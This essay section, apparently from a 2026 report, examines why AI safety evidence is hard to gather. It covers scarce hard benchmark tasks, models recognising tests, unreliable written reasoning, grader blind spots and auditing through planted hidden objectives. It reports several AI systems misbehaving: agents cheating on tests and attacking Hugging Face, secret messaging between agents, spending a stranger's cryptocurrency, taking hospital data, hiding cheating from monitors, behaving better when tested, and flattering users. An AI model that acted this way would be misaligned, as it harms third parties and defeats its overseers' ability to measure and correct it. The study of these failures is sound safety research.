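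American law asks companies to report what matters to investors, so some of this gap is expected. Its size also depends on how finely one sorts the risks. Allmendinger and colleagues found that half of the incidents belonged to a type the company never disclosed, but the share would fall to 26 per cent if any mention of harm from AI counted as disclosure. The study also covered only incidents that had already reached a public database, and a harm that nobody has recognised appears in neither the database nor the company's report.

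### Running out of hard questions

Developers can test a model before they release it instead of waiting for incidents. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Evaluations have improved a good deal, but in several ways they are getting harder to rely on as models become more capable.

The simplest problem is a shortage of difficult tasks. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time. When METR updated its results in May 2026, only 5 of its 228 tasks took a person 16 hours or more, and it called measurements above that length unreliable. If a model completes four of those five tasks, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate on such tasks runs from about 28 to over 99 per cent. A developer would learn almost nothing from these results about whether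 a model can work alone for a week.

Harder tasks are the obvious remedy, but tasks can also be too hard. The test behind the Hugging Face attack had 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their secret messages. Agents that could not solve a problem rarely gave up, and some looked for ways to cheat instead. Many had already found the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had got it. They went on attacking Hugging Face for days, though this could not improve their scores.

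An evaluation that no model can pass may produce the behaviour it was meant to warn of. Observing that behaviour is useful if the test environment contains it.

### When the model knows it is a test

A safety test may make an AI model look safer than it is if the model behaves better when it recognises the test. In September 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI for deception, and OpenAI reported on an attempt to train models not to act covertly, for instance by hiding information from the user or secretly breaking a rule. The training cut the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered this reasoning to make the models more aware of being tested, and more common when they made the models less aware. The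 researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models getting better at recognising tests.

Invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real tasks. It recognises 80 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. The tests will then show a rate of

5% × (1 − 0.8) = 1%

Now suppose further training teaches the model to recognise 96 per cent of tests but leaves its real behaviour unchanged. The measured rate falls to 0.2 per cent, and the developer reports a fivefold improvement in safety.

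The problem has grown since then. Apollo examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no flagrant misbehaviour. But the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without considerably more work. Apollo was honest to say so, and Anthropic was honest to publish it, but Anthropic still released a leading model without the outside assessment it had asked for.

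Realistic tests would help, since a model cannot easily distinguish them from ordinary work. Developers can also replay old conversations with real users, or examine the model's internal activity for signs that it has detected a test. Neither method fully solves the problem, because the most dangerous situations have no ordinary equivalent.

### Reading the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can read it. In 2026 this reasoning was revealing. One agent in the Hugging Face attack wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized". According to Forlini, the agent that paid with a stranger's cryptocurrency considered whether this was ethical and decided that the money was "effectively abandoned". Chemists had no comparable record to read when they investigated where CFCs went.

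The notes help only if somebody reads them in time. After the attack, OpenAI used automated monitors to review the reasoning and found that serious cheating had become more frequent during a training run that helped produce the model mainly responsible. But the company had first improved those monitors using what it learned from the attack, so they were good at finding what people by then knew to look for.

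Models may also leave important information out of their written reasoning. In an OpenAI experiment that Bowen Baker and colleagues published in 2025, a monitor read a model's reasoning during training and penalised the model for planning to cheat. The model went on cheating but stopped mentioning it. Models may leave things out even without such pressure. Anthropic found in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to answer a question, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time. In September 2026 OpenAI warned, in connection with its GPT-6 Astra model, that written reasoning may become less informative.

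An AI model can react to measurement in two ways. It may behave differently when it recognises a test. Its developers also reward it during training according to their measurements, so a measurement error changes the model itself. By contrast, British scientists measured ozone over Antarctica for thirty years without changing it, and NASA's misplaced doubts about its own readings did not make the hole grow.

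Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher whom Forlini quotes, suspects that this happened at OpenAI. If an automated grader misses an agent's cheating, it gives the agent full marks, and training then makes the cheating more likely. A grader's blind spot can therefore make a hazard worse, unlike a blind spot in chemistry. The agent that downloaded 24 years of hospital data had a grader that marked some of its answers correct.

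### AI that examines AI

In some ways, AI is easier to study than any other technology. A developer can keep a complete record of what an AI did and search it later with better tools, whereas nobody can go back to 1930 and watch a particular man smoke. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching such records. A developer can also run controlled experiments by copying a model, changing one thing and running it again a thousand times. AI can do much of the searching.

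Hugging Face's AI monitoring picked out an intrusion from many routine alerts, and AI agents then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. At one point, safety measures in commercial models blocked analysis of the attack commands, so the company had to use a freely available Chinese model on its own computers.

AI can also look for subtler faults. OpenAI had models read past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the company's rules for its models. Users had only hinted at some of the problems. A method like this could catch harms that users never complain about, but it will miss any that leave the user content, most obviously flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI released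 a ChatGPT update that had done well in tests with users because people liked it, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much.

Researchers can plant hazards in an AI system and then measure what share of them testers find, which is impossible with the historical record. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Four teams who did not know this then looked for anything wrong with the model, and all but one found the hidden aim. The team that missed it could only talk to the model and had no access to its inner workings or training data. Outside testers often have no more access than that.

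Later in 2025 Anthropic gave the same task to AI agents. A single agent found the hidden aim in about 13 per cent of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. These results are respectable for a new method, and they are real detection rates because the number of hazards was known. However, people chose what to plant, and a fault that nobody has thought of may be harder to find than a planted one.

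Anthropic has gone on to let AI do the safety research itself. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a test in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 proposed and tried out their own ideas, and recovered 97 per cent of the "performance gap". The gap measures how much a strong model loses when a weaker supervisor trains it:

gap recovered = (result − weak supervisor's score) / (best possible score − weak supervisor's score)

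If the supervisor scores 60 and the strong model could reach 80 with perfect supervision, recovering 97 per cent of the gap means reaching 79.4. The question matters because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. The agents did far better than the human researchers who tried the same problem.

This is the best evidence so far for Amodei's view that capable models speed up safety research, and for Anthropic's older argument that such research requires them. But the agents had a score to aim at, and they also found ways to raise it without solving the problem. Most safety questions, such as whether a model would betray its users if it could, have no known answer to score against. Agents that share a blind spot can also agree on a wrong answer, as in other sciences.

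### Acting on incomplete evidence

When testing does find a hazard before release, a company can act quickly. On 19 July OpenAI began shutting down the tests involved in the attack. It then locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its next large training runs. In September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted scope in internal tests. Refiners took decades to remove lead from petrol, but drivers already depended on leaded petrol, and no customer yet depended on GPT-6.1 Astra. Collingridge thought a technology was easy to control at this early stage, and in this case the developer also knew something about the danger.

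It is unclear how long companies will keep doing this, since each delay costs money and a competitor may not wait. Outsiders also hear of the hazards a company chooses to report. On 16 September, OpenAI announced rules for itself in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six new reports. Any employee can now flag an incident for review. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the deadlines as six business days for cases that are ready to publish and twelve for those that need a little more investigation. Complex cases, which are likely to include the most serious ones, have no deadline. OpenAI cautions that the reports do not show how often its models misbehave, so readers cannot tell whether a longer list means more incidents or a more thorough search.

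The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than a hundred experts helped write, discusses what governments should do while the evidence is inconclusive. If they act early, they may impose rules that prove useless or entrench the wrong practices, but the harm may come before the evidence is conclusive. The report also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. It recommends using several imperfect safeguards against the same danger, so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to harm.

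That advice is sound as long as the safeguards do not all fail for the same reason. Training, testing and monitoring may fail together if each relies on a similar AI model as its judge. Hugging Face's alarm worked in July because it belonged to another company and did not depend on OpenAI understanding its own agents.

Some useful measures require little effort, so little is lost if the danger proves small. Developers can keep full records of what their agents do, warn the owner of an affected system at once, and let outside investigators choose which dates to examine. In the Medicare case, a prompt warning on 12 August would have led to the portal being closed about a month sooner. Australia's government, which now plans an AI safety law for 2027, could have required such a warning without settling any question about superintelligence.
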